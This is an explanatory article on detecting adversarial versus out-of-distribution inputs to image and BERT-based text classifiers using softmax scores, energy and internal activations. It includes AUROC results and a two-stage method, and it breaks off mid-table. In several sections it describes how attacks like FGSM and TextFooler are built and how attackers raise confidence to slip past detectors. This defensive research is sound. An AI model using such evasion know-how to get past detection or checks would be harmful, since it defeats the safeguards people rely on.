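# Distinguishing adversarial from out-of-distribution inputs using only model outputs

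## The kinds of input and what a model's outputs reveal

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. People build one by giving a learning algorithm many labelled examples, then use it on new pictures. A standard small example is the handwritten-digit classifier, usually trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. It returns one of ten labels, whatever picture it is given.

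Suppose a digit classifier receives four images. The first is a clean handwritten 3. The second is the same 3 with its pixel brightness changed so slightly that anyone would still read it as a 3, but the classifier labels it 8. The third is a handwritten letter B, which the classifier also labels 8. The fourth is a square of random grey pixels, which it may well label 8 too. Someone who sees only the outputs would then have three 8s that are wrong for different reasons. How well they can tell these apart depends on how the inputs differ and how much of each output they can see.

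### Four definitions

The clean 3 is an *in-distribution* input, meaning it comes from the same source as the training data. The classifier can still make an ordinary error on such an input if the handwriting is bad enough.

The altered 3 is an *adversarial* input. Someone changed it on purpose so that the model errs, while a person would still give it its original label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap way to make such inputs, the fast gradient sign method. It starts from an input x with correct label y and works out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error J. Then it moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

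η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's weights and η is the change added to the picture. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the effects add up. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, the score shifts by εmn, so an image with more pixels needs a smaller change to each for the same shift. Goodfellow and his co-authors tested this on a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε set to 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily because nearly every MNIST pixel is clearly either ink or paper.

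The clause about the original label matters because changing an input can also change its true class. If someone closes the two loops of a 3 with a pen, it becomes an 8, and a classifier that answers 8 is correct. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) therefore judges the model's answer against the label that people gave the clean original, and assumes that a small change does not change the true class. The paper also corrects the common misunderstanding that an adversarial change must be invisible.

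The letter B is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, one that comes from a different source than the training data, such as a class that was not in that data. Someone has to decide what counts as the same source. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, give the example of two collections of film reviews, one long and one short. Each collection is OOD for a model trained on the other if sources are defined by length, but not if they are defined by topic and task.

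An input is *meaningless* if a person would assign it to none of the model's classes, as with static. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) distinguishes such images, which it calls "rubbish class examples" and "fooling images", from adversarial ones, and notes that models can still classify them confidently. Taken literally, this definition also covers the letter B when the model classifies digits, since no careful person would call it a digit. Static is the extreme case because it fits no other category either.

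| Input | How it came about | Source | A person's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean 3 | Ordinary handwriting | Same as the training data | 3 |
| Altered 3 | Changed to mislead the model | Started as a training-like digit | 3 |
| Letter B | Ordinary handwriting | Different | B, so none of the ten |
| Static | Random numbers | Different | None at all |

### Where the groups overlap

The columns of that table cover different kinds of fact. An input is adversarial because of how it was produced and which label it keeps, OOD because of where it came from, and meaningless because of how people interpret it. The same input can therefore meet two of the definitions.

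Whether the altered 3 counts as OOD depends on the definition. Researchers on OOD inputs distinguish a *semantic shift*, in which new classes appear, from a *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but the old labels still apply. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) counts adversarial changes as covariate shifts, which makes the altered 3 a kind of OOD input. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers two definitions. If an OOD input is one from a different distribution, the altered 3 qualifies. If it is one to which the model cannot or should not generalize, the altered 3 seems not to qualify, because the classifier should still answer 3.

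This is part of a wider dispute over whether a change in appearance alone should ever make an input OOD. Most work on OOD detection looks only for new classes, on the grounds that a good classifier should still recognize a 3 written in thicker ink. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that a model whose predictions flag every mild change in appearance generalizes badly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues instead that some changes make an image unsuitable for the task, and that a label that is correct by coincidence shouldn't be trusted. Both positions can be right because changes in appearance range from harmless to ruinous, so what counts as OOD depends on the application.

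OOD inputs can also be adversarial. *HALO* (2025) describes an attack that starts from an OOD input, such as the letter B, and searches for a small change that makes a detector classify it as in-distribution, even though a person would still read it as a B.

Attackers can also create inputs from scratch. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition, under which an input is adversarial if an attacker supplied it to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. The paper considers attackers ranging from those limited to undetectable changes to those free to submit anything. Spammers, for instance, compose whole images to get past filters, and other researchers have built sounds that people cannot understand but voice assistants act on as commands. Under the narrower definition, those sounds are meaningless rather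 than adversarial because they have no original label to keep, but the voice assistant's owner would still want to know that someone made them on purpose.

A model's output does not include an input's source or history. A digit classifier's scores show which of ten digits fits an image best, not whether the image came from a different source, a distinction that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* stresses. The scores reveal even less about how the image was made, because the same pixels could in principle come from a faulty scanner or an attacker. Detection from outputs works only when a group of inputs produces a statistical pattern in those outputs. Gilmer et al. point out that any attack designed without using the defender's model produces some stable pattern of inputs, which a detector can learn. An attacker who fits each input to the defender's model need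 not produce such a pattern.

### Why the difference matters

Suppose a bank reads cheques with the digit classifier. The altered 3 has a correct label, which Chiang and Lee propose to recover by turning the input back into a harmless one before classifying it. None of the ten digits is correct for the letter, so they want the model to make no prediction. The altered 3 is also evidence that someone is trying to cheat the bank, and that person will probably try again with another version.

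Each response works badly on the other kind of input. A repair step can remove all the noise from an image of a B, and the classifier will still label it as a digit. A rule that discards every altered input lets an attacker easily block valid cheques by altering them. Jaziri and colleagues make a similar point about OOD inputs alone, which may call for denoising the input, discarding it or retraining the model. If letters arrive every day, for example, the bank may need a classifier trained on letters.

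A detector that labels inputs only as normal or abnormal does not distinguish adversarial inputs from out-of-distribution ones. Chiang and Lee observe that it is unclear how such a detector labels the kind of input it was not designed for. A detector that flags anything unlike clean digits labels the altered 3 abnormal, like the letter, while one that flags only non-digits labels it normal, like the clean 3.

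### Levels of output-only access

An observer with output-only access sees the model's predictions but not its weights, gradients or internal activations. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, in contrast to white-box access to everything and gray-box access to some intermediate values. The attacker may know more than the observer. The fast gradient sign method, for example, needs the weights. Attackers without the weights can estimate the gradient from repeated queries or prepare their inputs on a similar model of their own.

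*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts black-box services by whether they return only the label, scores for the top few classes, or scores for all classes. If a service returns only the label, the observer of the altered 3 sees "8" but no scores.

The scores start out as *logits*, one raw number per class, which can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. Say the altered 3 gets a logit of 5 for "8", 4 for "3" and 0 for each of the other digits. The *softmax* formula turns logits z into probabilities p:

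pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking the exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. The result is about 70% for "8", 26% for "3" and half a percent for each of the rest. An observer who sees these probabilities, and not just the label, knows that the model also gave "3" a substantial probability.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −5, −6 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A letter that matched every digit poorly could produce those lower logits, and only an observer who could see the logits would be able to tell it from the altered 3. The probabilities must sum to one over the ten digits, so they only compare the digits with each other, and no probability can go to "none of these".

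Repeated queries give the observer more information, because the observer can alter the input slightly and see how the answer changes. They also take time and money, and Zhang and colleagues note that averaging over many altered copies multiplies the cost by the number of copies, for example by 64. Answers may also vary when the input stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and got slightly different numbers each time, partly because other users' requests are processed in the same batch. A small difference between two answers therefore means little until the observer has averaged over repeats.

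An observer can also give several models the same input and see whether they agree. This is of limited use because different models often misclassify the same adversarial input.

### What prediction services return

Commercial services rarely return all the softmax probabilities, and they hardly ever return logits. Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models* describes a single-label classifier that returns one label and one confidence score. The multi-label version gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.5 for the same picture, which add up to more than one. Google's general-purpose Vision service returns ten labels by default, each with a score from 0 to 1. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) found that the service's scores did not sum to one and that the number of scored classes varied between queries. Amazon's image service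 omits every label below 55% confidence unless the user changes the setting. In an example on AWS's *DetectLabels* page, a lighthouse gets 98%, a rock 79% and the sea 75%. These scores are not softmax probabilities, though they look like them, so a method that relies on the scores having a fixed total cannot be applied to them directly.

A language model can also serve as a classifier if the prompt asks for a label. It computes one logit for each *token*, or piece of text, in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them for between 5 and 20 tokens.

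*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) documents shrinking access to log-probabilities among the largest closed models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 log-probabilities, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. When a model answers with a single digit, five tokens cover at most half of the ten possible answers. Google's Gemini stopped returning log-probabilities with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. Where they are unavailable, an observer can ask the model to state its confidence in words, but that statement is another output and doesn't show the underlying probabilities.

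### Thresholds and AUROC

A *detector* computes a score for each input from what the observer sees and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a higher score means a more unusual input, three clean digits score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and three letters score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.25 catches all the letters but also flags one clean digit, while a threshold of 0.50 flags no clean digits but misses one letter. The choice between them depends on which mistake is worse.

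Researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. They vary the threshold across all its values, plot the share of letters flagged against the share of clean digits flagged, and measure the area under the curve. This area equals the chance that a random letter scores above a random clean digit. In the example, the letter scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

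A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. If a bank receives 10,000 clean digits and 10 altered ones, a detector that flags 90% of the altered digits and 5% of the clean ones raises 509 alarms, of which 9 are correct. For rare targets, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also using the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account the share of alarms that are correct.

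AUROC also compares only two groups at a time. A detector may give letters and altered digits the same scores while separating each group from clean digits with an AUROC near 1. Jaziri and colleagues found a similar pattern with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Several detectors, some using outputs and some using internal activations, separated clean photographs well from each kind of unusual input, but the scores of the unusual kinds overlapped heavily. Flipped photographs and photographs altered by the fast gradient sign method both scored close to the clean ones.

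## Scores computed from a single prediction

The detectors that require the least computation reduce a prediction the model has already made to one number. They need no further queries, second model or retraining. Four formulas are in common use, and all rest on the assumption that a classifier's outputs are weaker or less decisive on unusual inputs than on familiar ones.

### Four formulas

The *maximum softmax probability*, or MSP, is the probability of the predicted class:

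MSP = maxᵢ pᵢ

Training raises the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the training images, because the classifier's error shrinks as the correct class gets more probability. Nothing in training raises it on images of letters or static, so those should tend to score lower. *SABRE* (2026) describes MSP as the earliest score of its kind and still the most cited.

*Entropy* takes the other probabilities into account as well:

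H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. Suppose two images each get 70% for "8". The remaining 30% goes entirely to "3" for the first image and is spread evenly over the nine other digits for the second. Both images have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.7, but the first has an entropy of 0.61 and the second has an entropy of 1.27.

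The *maximum logit* is the largest raw score before the softmax, maxᵢ zᵢ. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed it for classifiers with many classes, where look-alike classes split the probability. For example, a classifier with a thousand classes might give a photograph of a husky a logit of 15 for "husky", 15 for "malamute" and 0 for everything else. The MSP is then only 50%, which looks suspicious even though the photograph shows a familiar kind of dog, while the maximum logit is still 15.

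Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits, called *energy* after a quantity in physics that is low for likely states:

E = −ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy is roughly the maximum logit with its sign flipped. The gap between the two is at most ln K for K classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes.

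The table applies the formulas to the altered 3, whose logits were 5 for "8", 4 for "3" and 0 for the other digits, and to two invented predictions from a three-class model.

| Score | Unusual inputs should score | Altered 3 | Logits (10, 2, 1) | Logits (2, −6, −7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | Low | 0.70 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Entropy | High | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Maximum logit | Low | 5 | 10 | 2 |
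| Energy | High | −5.35 | −10.0005 | −2.0005 |

### Same probabilities, different energies

The last two predictions in the table differ only in the overall level of their logits, which doesn't affect softmax. In both, the other two logits are 8 and 9 below the top one, so the predicted class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹), or about 0.9995. But their energies differ by exactly 8.

Liu and colleagues derived the general relation:

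ln MSP = E + maxᵢ zᵢ

On familiar images, the maximum logit tends to be high and the energy low. The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the sum of the two, so much of the difference a detector could use cancels out. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example with two photographs fed to a CIFAR-10 classifier, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number from outside it. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

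An observer who sees only probabilities can recover the gaps between logits, because ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ, as long as the service does not round small probabilities to zero. The observer can therefore compute any score that depends only on these gaps, but not the maximum logit or energy, which depend on the logits' absolute values.

Training explains why familiar images have larger logits. For a training image with correct class y, the usual training error is −ln p_y. A step that reduces this error raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The rise equals the sum of the falls, so the average logit stays the same while the largest one rises, and the energy drops. However, the training error depends only on the probabilities, which don't change when a constant is added to all the logits, so training never directly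 rewards low energy on familiar images. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that energy follows how likely an input is under the training distribution is therefore too strong.

The pattern can reverse. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested a model that predicts patients' survival from medical scans. Familiar scans produced strongly negative logits and scans made with different machine settings produced less negative ones, so an energy detector would have flagged the familiar scans.

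Energy did well on ordinary photographs in Liu and colleagues' 2020 tests. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six collections of OOD images, replacing MSP with energy cut the average *FPR95* from 51% to 33%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and MSP had the higher AUROC on two of the six collections. *Catalyst* (2026) nevertheless describes energy as the foundation of most later detectors that use logits.

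### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established MSP as the baseline score. In one experiment, they gave several kinds of non-digit images to a digit classifier with a 1.7% error rate and compared the MSPs with those of MNIST test digits.

| Input to the digit classifier | Average MSP | AUROC against digits |
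| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 86% | 0.96 |
| Printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Grey photographs of objects | 87% | 0.95 |
| Noise from a bell curve | 91% | 0.90 |
| Noise with all values equally likely | 83% | 0.99 |

The average confidences are far from the real probability of being right. A classifier can assign 91% confidence to a digit when the image is only static, partly because the softmax's exponentials turn small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The AUROCs are still good because most real digits score even higher, which makes the confidences useful for ranking inputs.

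The results are less encouraging for telling kinds of input apart. Real digits that the classifier misread had an average MSP of 86%, the same as the foreign characters. One kind of noise scored above 86% and the other below it, though the two look much alike to a person. So no range of MSP is unique to meaningless inputs, and OOD inputs in general can have almost any score.

Out-of-distribution inputs are hardest to detect when they are close to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested MSP on a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. The AUROC was 0.80 for words from Twitter but only 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The average MSP on the blog words was 93%.

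They also scored the image classifiers' predictions by their distance from an even split over all K classes, which equals ln K minus the entropy. Predictions with the same MSP can have different entropies, as the two 70% predictions do, but in these tests the two scores gave similar results.

### What attacks do to the scores

An attacker might alter an image of a 3 a little at a time and stop as soon as the classifier's label changes to 8. At that point "3" and "8" have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out that images left near this point are often easy to detect, because on many tasks the classifier's top probability for clean images is well above 50%.

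A tie between "3" and "8" doesn't determine how large their logits are. If both had a logit of 12 and the other digits had logits of 0, the energy would be about −12.7, lower than for the confident prediction (10, 2, 1), so an energy detector could miss an attack that MSP catches easily.

The attacker can also take a few more steps in the same direction, which increases the probability of "8" and raises the MSP to an ordinary level or beyond. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how much harder this makes the attack. They took CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly and searched for adversarial versions whose probabilities were about as far from an even split as those of clean images. Without this requirement, every search succeeded and the average size of the change was 0.43, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. When the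 distance from an even split had to be within one standard deviation of the clean average, 83% of searches succeeded and the average size rose to 1.38. Within a quarter of a standard deviation, 70% succeeded and the average size was 2.82.

Hendrycks and Gimpel correctly concluded that an attacker who evades the detector has to distort the image more, but the distortion was modest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of size 2.82 spread evenly over them alters each by about 5% of the brightness range. The searches also had to hit a narrow target and finish within 1,000 steps, whereas an attacker facing a detector that flags only low confidence can overshoot the target freely. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that attackers could already get past this detector.

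Later work found the same weakness in other detectors. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that OOD detectors have difficulty flagging inputs made with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found that altered OOD images reached confidence as high as that of normal images, and often higher. These images also defeated ODIN, a detector that perturbs the input before scoring it.

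Low confidence can therefore come from a careless attack, an unfamiliar object or bad handwriting. High confidence rules out only the careless attack.

### Newer scores and their benchmark results

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) explain why none of the older formulas works best in every case. The three formulas they compare all start from the maximum logit but differ in how the other logits affect the score. Large values among those logits make an input score as more familiar under energy and less familiar under MSP, and have no effect under the maximum logit formula.

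Which score works best depends on the network. Shijo and colleagues tested networks for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. On ResNet-50d, MSP had the lowest FPR95, at 78% against 86% for energy. On MobileNetV3, energy did better than MSP, at 64% against 75%. The maximum logit did best on a third network, Swin. An observer who doesn't know what kind of network is behind a service has no obvious way to choose a score.

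Their own method, ATLI, chooses which logits to use separately for each network. It sorts each example's logits from largest to smallest and finds the ranks at which familiar and artificial OOD examples differ most. It then adds the logits at those ranks to the maximum logit or subtracts them from it, depending on the direction of the difference. Half of the artificial examples are even blends of two training photographs, and the other half are made-up internal activations. An observer with output-only access could not use the second half, but using blended photographs alone lowered the average AUROC only from 0.869 to 0.864. The observer would still need the full logits and some familiar images; 1,000 images were enough.

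Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a simpler idea. Their score, LogitGap, is the average distance from the top logit to the others:

LogitGap = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ (z₁ − zⱼ)

Here z₁ is the largest logit and the sum runs over the other K − 1. Familiar images tend to have one high logit and low values for the rest, so their gaps are large. Both (10, 2, 1) and (2, −6, −7) score 8.5, because subtracting 8 from every logit in the first gives the second. LogitGap, like MSP, is unchanged by such a shift, although Liang and colleagues criticize softmax for discarding the size of the logits. This invariance helps an observer who sees only outputs, because the score can be computed from the probabilities alone.

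LogitGap works best with only the largest logits, because the many irrelevant classes add noise. The default is to use the top 20%. For ImageNet that is 200 classes, far more than the 5 to 20 log-probabilities that language-model services return. Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap does at least as well as MSP, but only if all the logits are first divided by a number above 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet. Ordinary softmax divides by 1, so the proof doesn't cover it, and the evidence for LogitGap in that case comes from benchmarks.

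*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 16 existing scores on five combinations of network and training data. It also tests its own score, CORE, which combines energy with information from inside the network. Each cell below gives the average AUROC, then the average FPR95.

| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues: CIFAR-10 | 0.90, 37% | 0.90, 48% | 0.90, 48% | LogitGap: 0.91, 35% |
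| Liang and colleagues: ImageNet | 0.77, 79% | 0.77, 77% | 0.75, 82% | LogitGap: 0.79, 75% |
| Shijo and colleagues: ImageNet, six networks | 0.82, 58% | 0.82, 55% | 0.81, 56% | ATLI: 0.87, 48% |
| Yang and colleagues: CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, five settings | 0.79, 71% | 0.81, 67% | 0.81, 66% | CORE: 0.85, 59% |

Energy's early advantage over MSP has not been consistent. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found a much worse FPR95 for energy than for MSP, the opposite of the 2020 result, though they used a different network and partly different OOD images. Access to the logits also helps less than the worked example might suggest. In the six-network test, GEN was the best score that used only probabilities. It is a variant of entropy computed from the largest tenth of the probabilities, and its AUROC of 0.85 was higher than those of the maximum logit and energy.

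Newer formulas do better, but the gains are small next to the remaining errors. On ImageNet, even ATLI accepts almost half of the OOD images when it accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones.

### Doubt about the label

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot remove these errors. The scores measure uncertainty about which label applies, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A digit classifier can be unsure about a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, which is a familiar kind of input, but confidently label the letter O, which is unfamiliar, as a 0.

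Li and colleagues first tested familiar but ambiguous inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, and human annotators had already identified these photographs. As expected, networks trained on ImageNet were less certain about them than about the rest. Li and colleagues then compared the ambiguous photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects from other classes. The detectors could barely distinguish the two groups, with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

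For the opposite case, they trained a small network only on cars and trucks and tested it on dogs. It labelled many of them trucks, and its confidence in those labels overlapped completely with its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold on the MSP could separate the two. Training had required only features that distinguish trucks from cars, and some dogs fell on the truck side. Large networks made similar mistakes. Their predictions on photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, were so confident that MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy all performed close to chance.

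In a broader test of 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD collections, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the other three scores. Results were worse on text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs based on image captions, which were not in its training data. Between 95% and 96% of these pairs were classified as in-distribution. The figure was 83% to 88% for material adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The caption result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's three possible answers still apply to captions, so a confident answer may well be correct.

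The paper also acknowledges that broad training helps. With MSP, FPR95 across the three collections was 71% to 83% for the small network ResNet-18 and 45% to 56% for the largest network, which was trained on images from across the internet. Some of this kind of improvement may come from networks having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects. In a test of 54 networks, AUROC jumped for those whose earlier training data included the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs.

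Doubt about the label is still a useful stand-in for how unusual an input is. In tests by Yang and colleagues, MSP, maximum logit and energy all had average AUROCs of around 0.8, and none fell below 0.74 in any of the five settings. Several methods that read internal activations varied far more, and one dropped to 0.37. A bank that wants people to check the strangest 5% of its cheques would do much better choosing them by MSP than at random.

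The two sides largely agree on the numbers. Yang and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 71% for MSP, slightly worse than the figure Li and colleagues present as a failure. An AUROC of 0.8 is good enough for deciding which inputs to check first, but too low to guarantee that nothing unfamiliar gets through.

Some poor results come from flawed benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose OOD set included a class that the model had been trained on, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, whose main examples do not depend on such a mistake.

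Yang and colleagues also accept that scores based on logits miss any OOD input that gets a confident prediction. They therefore look at the vector of activations just before the final layer. One part of this vector determines the predicted class's logit, and the rest points in a characteristic direction for in-distribution inputs from each class. For OOD inputs with the same logit, the rest usually doesn't point in that direction. Adding this check to the energy score improved AUROC in all five settings, but it requires access to the model's internal activations as well as its outputs.

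## Sorting inputs into three groups

The bank can't reliably tell from any of these scores whether an unusual image is a letter or an altered digit. A detector needs a measurement that differs between the two, and researchers have found such measurements mostly inside the network.

### One alarm for both kinds

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a single detector for OOD and adversarial images. It measures how far an image's internal activations lie from those of the training images:

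M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in one layer, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ describes how the activations vary around those averages. Deviations count more in directions where training images vary little. The score is near 0 for an image close to some class and strongly negative for an image far from all of them. The detector takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, with weights learned from examples of normal and abnormal images.

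On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector separated house numbers from normal photographs with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for MSP. It separated images made by four attacks from normal ones with AUROCs between 0.92 and almost 1. But Lee and colleagues tested each abnormal group only against normal images, never against the other abnormal group.

In one experiment, they chose the weights using only clean images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The detector still picked out images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.96. This is useful when you can't predict which unfamiliar images will arrive, but the weighted sum drops for both adversarial and unfamiliar images, so a low value can't be used to tell them apart.

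The detector does not always transfer so well. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa et al., 2025) adapted it to a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. With weights tuned on photographs of scenes, it detected other scenes with an AUROC of 0.99. With weights tuned on house numbers, its AUROC on scenes fell to 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every scene as more normal than the CIFAR-100 images. The same change in tuning data made no difference on VGG16, an older network.

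Jaziri and colleagues argue that the problem is using a single number. They prove that if different inputs share the same score, there are always two groups of inputs that differ from each other and from the normal data but have identical score distributions. They construct such groups by taking inputs with equal scores and making some more common and others rarer. The proof does not show that letters and altered digits are such a pair, and the evidence for that is experimental. Even with a small neural network trained for the job, they sorted unusual images by kind far less accurately than they told them from normal ones.

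Some systems abstain on any unusual input, without determining whether it is adversarial or out-of-distribution. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) make a classifier abstain when an image's activations lie too far from those of its predicted class. Under an assumption about how quickly activations change with the image, they prove that an altered training image will, with a chosen probability, either trigger an abstention or have been changed by more than a certain amount. Abstaining is appropriate for the letter B, but the altered 3 has a correct label, which the classifier doesn't give if it abstains.

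### Where unusual texts first stand out

Lee and colleagues add up the layers, which loses the information about which layer an input first looked unusual at. Chiang and Lee found in 2022 that, at least for text, this layer is a good clue to which group the input belongs to.

They used classifiers built from BERT, a 12-layer language model that developers adapt to a task by further training. One classifier judged whether long film reviews from the IMDB collection were positive or negative. A second did the same for the short reviews in SST-2, and a third sorted the news articles in AG-News into four topics. For each classifier, they used the other two collections and a set of Yelp restaurant reviews as OOD texts.

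The adversarial texts came from four attacks called TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, which replace words with synonyms until the classifier's label changes. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules for replacements. Each test combined 500 normal, 500 OOD and 500 adversarial texts, except that TF-adj succeeded too rarely to supply 500 against two of the classifiers. Chiang and Lee never put an altered text in the same test as its original.

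They first measured how closely each text's vocabulary matched that of the training texts. Adversarial texts scored much like normal ones because the attacks had replaced less than a quarter of the words. OOD texts usually scored lower, but IMDB reviews matched the AG-News training articles better than AG-News's own test articles did.

Chiang and Lee got a clearer result by scoring each layer's activations with nearly the same formula as Lee and colleagues. OOD texts were distinguishable from the first layer onward, and the second layer separated them best, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the worst case. Adversarial texts looked normal through the first nine layers and became distinguishable only in the last three. This is probably because an altered film review still has the vocabulary and style of a film review, which early layers detect, while later layers compute the classification that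 the attack has changed.

The classifier's maximum probability, a measure of its confidence, was close to 1 for most normal texts. For adversarial texts it varied widely, from an even split among the classes up to 1. For OOD texts it depended on the pair of datasets. The news classifier, for instance, was often quite confident about the topic of a short film review. Chiang and Lee concluded that maximum probability can be a poor way to detect OOD texts, even though it is a good way to detect adversarial ones.

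### The two-stage method

Chiang and Lee turned these patterns into a procedure with two thresholds:

1. Score the activations in the second layer. If the text is far from the training texts, call it OOD and stop.
2. Otherwise, look at the maximum probability. If it is low, call the text adversarial; if it is high, call it normal.

The order matters because some OOD texts also get low probabilities, and the second step would label them adversarial if the first had not removed them. The first step requires the classifier's internal activations. The second requires only its output, which usually worked better for this step than the last layer's activations.

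The first stage separated OOD texts from the other two groups with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 for the IMDB classifier, 0.97 to 0.99 for SST-2 and 0.86 to 0.93 for AG-News. The second stage separated adversarial from normal texts with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.98. Classifiers built from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, gave slightly better results overall.

For the second set of figures, Chiang and Lee assume that the first stage has caught every OOD text, which they call reasonable because its AUROCs are so high. The assumption is reasonable for the IMDB classifier but less so for AG-News, where the AUROC is 0.86 and the first stage misses many OOD texts, which the second stage then mislabels.

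In an appendix, Chiang and Lee tested both stages together. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a separate sample of normal texts, without using any OOD or adversarial examples, then counted how often the procedure put an input in the right group. Each table cell gives the second stage's AUROC, followed by the accuracy of the whole procedure, averaged over the three OOD collections.

| Attack | IMDB classifier | SST-2 classifier | AG-News classifier |
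| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 0.98, 89% | 0.90, 79% | 0.97, 77% |
| PWWS | 0.98, 88% | 0.88, 74% | 0.94, 69% |
| BAE | 0.97, 85% | 0.75, 64% | 0.89, 57% |
| TF-adj | 0.82, 69% | 0.85, 89% (40 adversarial texts) | 0.88, 61% (172 adversarial texts) |

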